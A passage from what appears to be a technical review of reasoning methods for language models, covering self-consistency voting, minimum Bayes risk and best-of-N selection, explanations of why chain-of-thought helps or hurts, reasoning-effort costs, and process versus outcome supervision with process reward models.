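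Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this pattern in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. He drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because voting greatly raised the chance of a right answer on a few questions.

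It would help to know in advance which questions to vote on. Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, answers were more often right when more of the samples agreed, and they proposed using low agreement as a warning sign. On Bahuguna's harder questions, high agreement was not a reliable sign of a right answer. Where Qwen's samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6 percent, lower than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Stopping early when the first eight samples largely agreed saved about a third of the samples but did not improve accuracy.

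Voting only when it helps could save a lot of computation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, calculated what a perfect rule for when to vote would achieve with two very small models and five samples. It would reach 109 to 174 percent of the accuracy of always voting, with 23 to 30 percent of the computation. But the rule has to know the right answers, so these figures are only an upper limit.

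### Voting with reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models still use voting. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) notes the strong results that o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 achieve with "consensus", which amounts to choosing the most common answer.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how reasoning changes the wrong answers that go into a vote. He used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off, so the parameters were the same in both conditions. His main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If the wrong answers are 12, 12, 12 and 15, three of the six possible pairs match, and the measure is 0.5.

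Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (five problem sets, each with two model sizes). For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the measure rose from 0.379 to 0.509. The result also held when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model repeatedly got wrong both with and without reasoning. Matching errors are harder to outvote, so reasoning should make voting less useful.

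However, the model also made fewer errors. On average, the share of problems where fewer than half of its eight samples were right fell from 36.9 percent to 13.6 percent. Althoubi then compared four reasoning models with four others on MATH-500. Voting over eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. It removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, so the reasoning models gained less because they had fewer errors to remove.

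He also tested whether confidence signals, such as token probabilities and output length, could improve the vote. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and problem set did significantly better than a plain count. The weighted vote nearly always chose the same answer as the plain count, much as in the 2022 experiment with PaLM.

In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500 from 98 to 99.2 percent with three samples and to 99.6 percent with 15, at about 15 times the cost of a single answer. He considers the extra cost hard to justify. But 15 samples eliminated four out of five errors, which could be worth the cost in a task where errors have serious consequences.

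For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 20 samples raised accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, by 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 250. On MATH-500, Flash-Lite's accuracy fell slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo attributes this to noise from the extra samples, but he had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so that model may have caused the drop. Voting over very few samples is unreliable too. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote over three samples lowered accuracy on GPQA by 2.5 points at about triple the cost.

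### When no two outputs match

A model asked for 40 stories about Andy, his dog and his friend Jane will write 40 different texts. Each gets one vote, so the result is a 40-way tie, even if 30 of the stories are about the same hidden garden, because the formula only counts exact matches. Wang and colleagues therefore restricted self-consistency to problems with a fixed set of answers. They wrote that it could extend to open-ended text if someone found a good measure of consistency between texts, such as whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

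Minimum Bayes risk selection, a method with a long history in machine translation, replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It compares every output with all the others and keeps the one with the highest average score:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u(y,y_j)$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the sampled texts and $u$ measures how well two texts agree. Suppose drafts A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.3. Leaving out each draft's comparison with itself, A averages 0.7, B 0.55 and C 0.45, so A wins. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed that self-consistency is the special case of this method in which $u$ is 1 if two final answers are identical and 0 otherwise.

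In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the sampled responses into one prompt and asked a language model to select the most consistent one "based on majority consensus". In one example, each response to an open question was a list of names, and no two lists were the same. The model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

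With eight samples, this method scored 90.2 percent on GSM8K using PaLM 2, almost matching the 90.4 percent from an ordinary vote, compared with 85.7 percent for greedy decoding. Accuracy fell with 16 samples, perhaps because the model processed the longer prompt less reliably or miscounted. The method also improved results where ordinary voting is impossible. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1 to 67.7 percent.

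Chen and colleagues mention creative writing as a task that ordinary self-consistency can't handle, but they did not test their own method on it. They acknowledge that the most consistent response is not necessarily the best, and their experiments with summaries suggest why consistency may be the wrong goal for creative writing. When they asked the model to pick the most detailed of eight summaries instead of the most consistent, a score for overlap with human-written summaries rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on government reports. Picking the best of the eight every time would have scored 46.1.

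Both methods choose one complete response and lose anything good in the others. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) instead looks for agreement between segments of the responses and uses it to produce a new response.

Best-of-N selection drops the idea of consensus. A person or a model gives each text a score $s(y)$ without comparing it with the others, and the highest score wins:

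$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y}s(y)$$

Choosing among 30 texts by scoring each one takes only 30 scores, whereas minimum Bayes risk selection takes about 900 comparisons. But someone has to supply a scorer that can recognize good work.

### The most typical story

In arithmetic, a typical answer is more likely to be right, because correct answers tend to match. But a story that resembles the model's other drafts probably just has the plot, tone and ending that the model produces most often. Bertsch and colleagues observe that an output unlike the rest may be dramatically better or worse than the consensus. If $u$ measures only similarity, it can give low scores both to a draft that becomes incoherent and to one with a brilliant, unexpected ending.

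Avoiding the worst drafts may still help a lot. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, sampled 30 responses to each of several hundred varied requests and used a language model judge to score them in place of human readers. For minimum Bayes risk selection, the judge scored each response using another response as the reference answer. For best-of-N, it used no reference. Minimum Bayes risk selection raised the win rate against GPT-4 by an average of 3.6 points over greedy decoding, compared with 1.7 for best-of-N. Its gains were largest on writing tasks, including creative writing.

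This is evidence against the idea that consensus only suits tasks with an answer key, but it is limited because the requests were general instructions rather than long stories, and another model, GPT-4o, decided the wins. The samples were also probably similar, since the researchers used a temperature of only 0.3. Their judge scored quality rather than resemblance, and when they used a measure of similarity in meaning instead, the results were 1.4 points worse than greedy decoding.

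Selecting by similarity causes a different problem when the drafts fall into distinct groups. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt asks for either a list of steps to fix it or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Among six candidates, ordinary minimum Bayes risk selection chose one that mixed some steps with a line for an email, because it was fairly close to all the others, even though it broke the instruction.

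They then built 3,000 test cases with several kinds of response, such as angry and happy replies to the same remark. The method's choice was the most representative of its own kind in only 36.3 or 48.3 percent of cases, depending on the similarity measure. If half of a model's drafts were comic and half tragic, the winner could be neither. One remedy they tested was grouping the drafts first and choosing within the largest group. This avoids the compromise but still favors the most common kind of story.

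How narrow that choice would be depends on how much a model's drafts vary. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 50 responses from each of 25 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time" formed two main clusters, a dominant one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". A vote on the underlying idea would select the river metaphor. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the two clusters and note that time was one of the least diverse topics in their analysis. They also found that prompting can make responses more varied. More variety gives a selection method better material, but choosing the most typical response would discard much of that variety.

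A scorer can rank an unusual draft first, so best-of-N looks like a better fit for fiction than voting. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested it on about 100 story premises. For each premise, Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories, people ranked them, and several scoring models each picked one. When the study's own scorer and a rival picked different stories, people had ranked the rival's choice higher less than 30 percent of the time. But even a perfect scorer could only have returned the best of the 16 stories the model had written.

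## Why written steps help, and on which tasks

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why a model that writes a chain of thought is more often right, even before voting or scoring selects among finished outputs. The steps may give the model more computation in sequence, connect facts it learned separately, or replace one large choice with several small ones. All three explanations could be true, but they lead to different expectations about which tasks should benefit.

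### More computation in sequence

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each new token. The layers work one after another, so their number limits how many operations the model can do in a row for each token. The scratchpad was meant to get around this limit.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps two cups at a time, a hundred times. To follow the ball, you need to know where it was before each swap. A model that answers straight away has to work through all hundred swaps in one pass through its layers. If it writes down the ball's position after every swap, each pass has to handle only one swap.

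*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a formal version of this intuition using Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that compute "and", "or" and "not". Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input is. Even the coin-flip puzzle is outside AC⁰, because its answer depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even. If the transformer writes *T* steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. In experiments, writing steps greatly raised accuracy on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as repeatedly squaring a number, especially for models with few layers.

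Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already proved a related result in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. A transformer of constant size can solve basic mathematical problems by writing out the derivation in ordinary mathematical notation.

The number of steps also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input length adds much more on sequential problems. For an input of 1,000 tokens, these chains would have about 10 steps and about 1,000 steps. The paper describes each written token as a kind of state that the model passes to its next computation. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that having a model write dots in place of reasoning didn't help, since a row of dots can't record where the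 ball is.

These proofs concern what a transformer could compute with the right parameters. They don't show that training finds those parameters, or that a model will write the necessary steps when prompted. But they suggest that written steps should help with long calculations where each result depends on the previous one, and should help little with questions that only require remembering a fact.

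### Facts learned separately

*Why think step by step?* (2023) proposes an explanation based on the training text. For example, a model might be asked what the climate is like in France's capital. Many texts mention France with Paris, or Paris with its oceanic climate, but fewer connect France's capital directly with a climate. The model may manage the direct answer, but it is more likely to succeed if it first writes that the capital of France is Paris, because each step then uses a link it has seen many times.

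If *A* is the subject of the question, *C* the answer and *B* the link between them, the model is in effect estimating

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

The formula holds when *A* affects *C* only through *B*. It is useful when the training text gives good estimates of both terms on the right but a poor estimate of the term on the left. The paper calls this property of the text "locality", meaning that things close together in the world tend to appear together, and distant things don't.

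On this account, steps should help with general knowledge as well as arithmetic, as long as the model has learned every fact the steps rely on. They can't supply a fact it hasn't learned, and they are unnecessary if the training text often states the answer directly.

### One large choice or several small ones

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as choosing among *m* possible answers. They argue that the probability of an error grows with the number of options as

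$$E\propto m^{2/d}\,D^{-1/d}$$

Here *D* is the number of training examples and *d* is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary.

Extra answer options raise the bound on the model's error in two ways. First, if the *D* examples are spread evenly over the *m* answers, each answer has only *D*/*m* of them, so a new question tends to be farther from the nearest example with the same answer. That distance grows as *m*^(1/*d*). Second, questions with different answers lie closer together, so the model's probabilities have to change more sharply between them. This sharpness also grows as *m*^(1/*d*). The error is at most the sharpness times the distance, so the bound grows as *m*^(2/*d*).

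To check the formula, the researchers trained an image classifier on the same photographs sorted into different numbers of categories. Its error grew roughly as *m*^0.31, where *m* is the number of categories. When they merged categories at random, the number of groups had almost no effect on the error. The theory assumes each answer has its own continuous region among the inputs, which a random mixture of categories lacks.

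A chain of thought replaces the single choice with a series of choices that have *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on up to *m*ₙ options. If every chain leads to a different answer, the product of these numbers is the total number of answers, *N*. The chance of going wrong somewhere is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Leaving out the factors that both methods share, the comparison is

$$\text{direct: }\prod_{k=1}^{n} m_k^{2/d}=N^{2/d}\qquad\text{with steps: }\sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k^{2/d}$$

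Steps help when the product is larger than the sum. With *d* = 2 the exponent is 1, so a choice with *n* options takes *n* units. The table shows the results for a question with 64 possible answers, with *d* = 4 for comparison. The units are arbitrary, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

| How the model reaches one of 64 answers | Cost, *d* = 2 | Cost, *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One step with 64 options | 64 | 8.0 |
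| Two steps with 8 options each | 16 | 5.7 |
| Three steps with 4 options each | 12 | 6.0 |
| Six steps with 2 options each | 12 | 8.5 |

With four possible answers and *d* = 2, the total is 4 for both a single direct choice and two choices between two options, so using steps doesn't help.

Steps of equal size give the lowest total. Choosing between 2 options and then among 32 gives a total of 34 at *d* = 2, compared with 16 for two steps of 8. The ideal number of options per step is *e*^(*d*/2), which is about 2.7 when *d* is 2 and about 7.4 when *d* is 4. That is why steps of 8 do best in the right-hand column, where six small steps are even worse than a direct answer. The ideal number of steps is (2/*d*) ln *N*, which here is about four when *d* is 2 and about two when *d* is 4.

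The same calculation shows that longer reasoning helps only up to a point. Suppose a model writes a longer chain than the problem needs, with several routes to each answer. If the original steps had many options, the extra length splits them into steps with fewer options, which reduces the error until each step has the ideal number. If the original steps already had fewer options than that, a longer chain only adds chances to make a mistake.

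Small transformers trained on artificial puzzles behaved this way, doing worse with longer chains when each step had few options and better when each had many. Nadgir and colleagues tested larger models with prompts that asked for increasing amounts of work, from showing only the important steps to checking every step twice. Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors on GSM8K and MATH-500 at an intermediate length. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern on problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, although the hardest group had no clear best length. The researchers say this doesn't prove that an ideal length exists. Telling a model to check everything twice also changes more than the length of its answer.

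They predict that a more capable model needs fewer steps because it captures more of the task's dimensions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites independent support from *When More Is Less* (2026), in which the best reasoning length shrank as models became more capable.

The theory is hard to apply to a particular question. It treats an upper limit on the error as the error itself, and it isn't obvious what to count as *N*. Counting possible answers gives two for a coin-flip puzzle, which suggests that steps are useless, yet they help enormously. In the researchers' own artificial puzzles, every final answer is 0 or 1, but *N* is the number of endpoints in a tree of deductions. They acknowledge that the number of options per step is hard to measure in real problems.

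They also say that the theory may not fully capture creative writing. It assumes that the model can easily tell which next steps are plausible, so that the only difficulty is picking the right one. That assumption suits what psychologists call convergent tasks, such as mathematics, logic and programming, where a huge variety of questions lead to a limited set of valid answers. In creative writing, the acceptable results are as varied as the prompts, and it is often unclear what the branches are, if the choices form a tree at all. Without a single right endpoint, the formula has no error to minimize. This explanation of why steps help in arithmetic therefore can't simply carry over to creative writing, though steps might still help there for other reasons.

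### Mathematics, logic and everything else

In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (CoT is short for chain of thought), Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, giving 1,218 comparisons. Writing out steps improved performance by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, performance averaged 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. They don't count this 0.7-point difference as a success for steps, because a chain of thought uses more computation and a fair test would give the direct method the same amount.

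They then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Written steps helped little or not at all on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects, as much as 95 percent of the total gain from step-by-step prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. An equals sign is a crude indicator that a question involves mathematics.

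Step-by-step prompts still produced a statistically significant benefit in 59 of 182 comparisons on tests of knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning. Nearly half of these were on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, mostly because of their mathematical questions. But 10 of the 14 models also improved on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, and six improved on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries. Both tests were designed to need several steps. So the benefit extends a little beyond mathematics and formal logic, though not to most everyday questions.

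Sprague and colleagues separated making a plan from carrying it out to find out what the steps were doing. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, but Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20 percent. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a short computer program. Then the models either answered directly from the program or worked through it in a chain of thought, or the researchers ran the program in Python.

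For many models and tests, most of the gain from written steps came from working through a plan, especially in mathematics. Writing a plan and then answering directly gave only a small part of the gain. Python did better still in most cases, and so did an automatic theorem prover on logic puzzles. The authors conclude that a chain of thought is a poor but universal substitute for such tools. Asking for steps may do so little for a model that has misunderstood the question because it only helps the model carry out the wrong plan more carefully.

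These results best fit the account based on sequential computation and give less support to the one based on separately learned facts. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, written steps brought no overall improvement. MuSiQue is an imperfect test of that second account, though, because the facts come from a set of documents and the model doesn't have to recall them.

Almost all of the tests had short answers. The exception was BiGGen Bench, where models write free-form responses and a model judge scores them from 1 to 5. Sprague and colleagues told the models to plan each response first and showed the judge only the response. The share of responses scoring 4 or 5 rose only slightly, even though the test includes mathematical questions, and scores on questions of that type rose much more in other formats. The researchers suggest that a plan alone may not be enough.

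### When steps lower the score

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this research to look for tasks where a chain of thought might hurt a language model's performance. They expected it to do so where people fail for a reason that also applies to models, such as the limits of language, but not where people fail because of something like a short memory.

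In one task, an artificial grammar generates strings of letters. The model sees 15 examples and must decide whether a new string follows the same grammar. Invalid strings differ from a valid one by a single letter. People often learn to recognize the valid strings without being able to state the rule. Across 4,400 problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5 percent to 64.4 percent when the prompt asked for steps. Of the eight models tested with and without steps, seven got worse and Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't change significantly.

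The paper's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares two different models. On a smaller set of problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0 percent without steps, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7 percent. Because the models also differ in other ways, GPT-4o's own loss of 23 points is better evidence of the effect of written steps.

All six models in a face-recognition task also did worse when they wrote out steps. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0 to 51.2 percent. The models had to pick out a person from five pictures of people who all fitted the same verbal description, so words such as "brown hair" were no help in telling them apart.

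The third task shows most clearly how reasoning can mislead a model. The model had to learn which of two labels went with each of ten vehicles, and it received the correct label after every guess. One feature predicted the label 80 percent of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique color, so the model could remember the answers. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score the 80 percent rule would give, even though the correct labels were in its prompt.

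Liu and colleagues didn't expect written steps to hurt models on three other tasks that people do worse after deliberation. Steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting some logical contradictions from 53.2 to 93.9 percent. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model at spotting contradictions without steps, got worse with them on two of the three sets of sentences. Steps made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water. When models had to choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features, most did better with steps, perhaps because they could look back at every feature. In the version published in 2025, Liu and colleagues describe the effects in these three tasks as mixed.

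### Newer models and longer chains

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and most of their evidence concerns short prompts. Zhu and colleagues tested long documents and found gains outside mathematics, which goes against the idea that steps help only with symbols and equations. Averaged over five large models, a chain of thought added 2.0 points for inputs under 32,000 tokens, 6.2 for those between 32,000 and 96,000, and 5.8 for longer ones. It didn't help with finding a single planted sentence, which most models could already do perfectly. The researchers suggest that longer documents require more steps to find and combine information. The longest group had only 89 questions, so a gain of 5.8 points is about five questions per model.

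Most of the recent research compares models with their reasoning mode on and off, which is a different matter from adding a sentence to a prompt. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, analyzed 151 runs on seven tests to see whether the reasoning was worth its cost. For a reasoning model *r* and a baseline *b* that doesn't reason, their score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{accuracy}_r-\text{accuracy}_b}{\text{tokens}_r/\text{tokens}_b}$$

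A gain of five percentage points for five times as many tokens gives a score of 1, which counts as breaking even. That threshold is arbitrary, and someone who badly needs the right answer would accept a lower score.

Average scores were highest on AIME and also above 1 for programming problems and for instructions with several precise requirements. They were low on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, though both tests are hard. Wani and colleagues conclude that it matters whether each step depends on earlier ones, not how difficult the task is. This closely matches what Sprague and colleagues found for prompts, although instruction following was not on their list. Wani and colleagues count GPQA Diamond as a test of recall, which is debatable for graduate-level science questions.

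More reasoning brings diminishing returns. When GPT-5.2 went from medium effort to its highest setting, its accuracy on AIME rose by 2.3 points, but its score fell from 8.0 to 3.8. On MMLU-Pro, its accuracy rose by 1.5 points and its score fell from 1.3 to 0.3. The highest setting lowered accuracy in two cases, by 1.7 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond and by 0.5 points for GPT-5.2 on programming. The first loss is three or four questions out of 198, so either loss could be due to chance.

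Extra effort can still improve test scores substantially. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 percent, while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy typically rises with the length of the reasoning, reaches a peak and then falls. On trivial problems, reasoning models sometimes write tens or hundreds of times as much as other models for almost no gain. Some of the link between long reasoning and failure may reflect the difficulty of the problems, since a model that is stuck keeps writing. Experiments that control the length are more convincing. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that limiting thinking tokens reduced errors on questions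 about what other people believe or intend. It also describes models working backward from the multiple-choice options to justify one of them. Having them reason first and look at the options afterward made them harder to mislead.

Outside mathematics, the effect of written reasoning often depends on the question and the model. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped when a remark wasn't meant literally, because the model could reconsider its first reading. It hurt on some trick questions and simple physics, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual letters, such as recognizing palindromes. Reasoning mode made Qwen3.6-27B worse at some of them and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B.

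Reasoning can also keep a model from using a better tool. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where a model worked through a calculation in its chain of thought and got it wrong. Without reasoning, the same model passed the problem to a code tool and got it right.

### What the request is worth now

In 2022, the prompt "Let's think step by step" made a model write out steps it would otherwise have skipped. By 2024, as Sprague and colleagues noted, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems. The prompt makes little difference unless the model would otherwise answer directly.

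Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, measured how much step-by-step prompts still help on graduate-level science questions. Non-reasoning models improved slightly on average, but their answers became more variable, and they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing. The prompts slowed replies from both kinds of model.

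Asking a model to reason step by step can even make its performance worse. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites research in which chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered the performance of reasoning models on a variety of tasks from cognitive psychology. Performance fell less in models without built-in reasoning.

The same guide nevertheless recommends telling a reasoning model to "think hard". In its example, ChatGPT was asked to count the references in a document, thought for less than five seconds, and gave the wrong number. In a new conversation, it thought for about 400 seconds and got the number right. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that such phrases are still useful with models that choose how long to think, because a prompt can push them to think longer. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API can instead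 set the effort level directly, from none to the maximum.

Advice to users has been slow to change. *How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still recommends chain-of-thought prompts for reasoning and logic, and having the model draft and revise for stories and other content.

More elaborate procedures can still improve on a single request if the token budget is large enough. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports. One system looked up evidence and answered in a single call. The other first planned what to look up, then checked its answer and, if the budget allowed, tried again. The budgets count input tokens at a lower rate because they are cheaper. With 1,000 tokens per question, the single call got 18 percent right and the planning system 0.1 percent, because the plan used up the tokens needed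 for an answer. With 1,500 tokens, the planning system got 24 percent right and the single call 20.6 percent. At the largest budget, 42,000 tokens, they got about 44 and 40 percent. The 1,500-token budget allowed only one attempt, so the planning system's lead there can't have come from retrying, and the plan probably helped it find better evidence.

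## In what sense these prompts supervise a process

The prompts in these experiments ask a model for steps, plans and checks, but they don't add anyone to judge whether a step is right. Whether they count as process supervision depends on the definition, since people use the term for showing a model a process, eliciting one, and giving feedback on its steps.

### Showing, eliciting and giving feedback

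Worked examples show a process. When Wei and colleagues wrote out the steps for a problem about Olivia buying bagels, they decided what a good chain of thought looks like, and the model continued the pattern. They had no further influence once the model began writing. When LaMDA wrongly wrote that Gretchen had 80 silver coins, nobody corrected it, and its parameters stayed the same for the next question.

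The prompt "Let's think step by step" elicits a reasoning process without giving an example of one, so the person who types it doesn't need to know how to solve the problem.

In the strict sense, process supervision is feedback on the steps a model writes. A person or program grades a step, and the grade then affects which output the software keeps or how the model's parameters change.

In a wider sense, process supervision also covers training on steps that people wrote, as in the study by Uesato and colleagues. *COIG-Writer* uses the term similarly, for training on texts paired with reconstructed reasoning. A few-shot prompt also contains human-written steps, but nothing penalizes the model for departing from them. Uesato and colleagues exclude their prompted model when ranking methods by type of supervision, because it has "no finetuning procedure to supervise".

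Self-consistency is even further from process supervision in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues called it "entirely unsupervised" because it needs no labels or training. It also votes on final answers without evaluating the steps.

| Method | Source of the steps | What the method checks |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | the model | nothing |
| Worked examples in the prompt | the model, following a person's pattern | nothing |
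| Self-consistency | the model, many times over | agreement between final answers |
| Training on human-written solutions | a person | the model's match with each word of the solution |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | the model | the final answer |
| Step scores, in training or selection | the model | each step |

Steps can still be good without supervision, and in grade-school arithmetic they usually are. Uesato and colleagues had people read solutions that PaLM produced with worked examples and voting, and 14.0 percent of those with the right answer contained a wrong step. Wei and colleagues had found almost no such cases when they read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions, but they marked more leniently.

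### How a process reward model scores a solution

A process reward model, usually itself a language model, learns from a limited number of step labels. After each step, it uses the question and the steps so far to estimate the probability that the step is correct.

The labels normally stop at the first mistake. One solution that Lightman and colleagues reproduce calculates the average score of a class in which 20 students scored 80, eight scored 90 and two scored 100. The model correctly set up the total as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2, but then incorrectly simplified it to 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100, which gives an average of 83.33 instead of 84. The reward model flagged the incorrect step. The later steps are correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers, so a labeler who continued would have to decide whether to mark them right or wrong.

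Another reason Lightman and colleagues stopped there was to keep the comparison between process and outcome supervision simple. Process supervision then gave only one extra piece of information, the location of the first error.

To compare whole solutions, the software needs one number for each. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, write it as a product:

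$$r(Q,s)=\prod_{t=1}^{K} p(\text{step } t \text{ has no error}\mid Q, s_1,\dots,s_t)$$

Here $Q$ is the question and $s_1,\dots,s_K$ are the steps. Multiplying the steps' probabilities treats a solution as correct only if every step is correct. If a solution's four steps have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.98, its score is 0.55. The average would be 0.88, which would obscure the doubtful third step.

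Multiplying the step scores also favors short solutions. Ten steps scored at 0.97 each give a product of 0.74, while thirty give 0.40. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, but the choice hardly mattered in the experiments by Lightman and colleagues. Choosing solutions by the product gave a correct one for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 77.6 percent for the minimum.

A reward model can miss a mistake. In another problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The reward model accepted a solution based on five favorable outcomes out of 30, one for each color. There are actually ten, because Bob has two balls of the color Alice gave him and can return either.

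### Similar answers, different steps

Uesato and colleagues found that the two kinds of supervision led to similar accuracy on final answers, including when a reward model chose among 96 solutions to each GSM8K problem. When that reward model was trained on final answers, the error rate was 16.6 percent for a model trained on final answers and 14.8 percent for one trained on human-written solutions. Training on final answers requires one to four tokens of human-supplied text per question, while training on written solutions requires hundreds.

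The models differed more in how often their steps were wrong. Of the first model's right answers, 12.4 percent came from a solution with at least one wrong step, compared with 3.8 percent for a model trained on human-written solutions and then on step scores. Because the raters often disagreed, the first figure could be anywhere from 2.1 to 22.8 percent and the second from 0.5 to 7.1 percent.

Besides receiving different feedback, the two models had different starting points, one with five examples in a prompt and the other with training to imitate thousands of human solutions. Uesato and colleagues also took a model that had imitated those solutions and rewarded it only for final answers. With a reward model again choosing the solution, 3.7 percent of its right answers contained a wrong step. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the human examples rather than the step scores.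 The examples and the scores both count as process supervision in the wider sense, but only the scores count in the strict sense.

One reward model was trained only on whether each solution reached the right answer. Surprisingly, its judgments matched human labels of the steps 85 percent of the time, but matched its own training labels, which were based on final answers, only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. In arithmetic, wrong steps seldom lead to right answers, so feedback on answers also teaches a model a good deal about steps. The researchers warn against expecting this in other fields.

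### More labels and harder problems

Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for process supervision. They tested models based on GPT-4 on MATH problems, which are much harder than those in GSM8K. One model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model picked one. The process reward model, trained on the 800,000 step labels, picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote. The process reward model's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

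"Let's Verify Step by Step" repeated the test on recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, which the models could not have seen in training. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, the process model got 72.9 percent right, the outcome model 63.8 and majority voting 61.3. In competition mathematics, the process model led the outcome model by only four points.

These comparisons are not quite fair, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome model learned from more than ten times as many solutions as the process model, drawn at random. Human labelers graded the process model's solutions, and they mostly saw ones that a reward model had rated highly despite their wrong answers, since these were likely to reveal the reward model's mistakes. About 14 percent of the solutions they labeled ended in a right answer.

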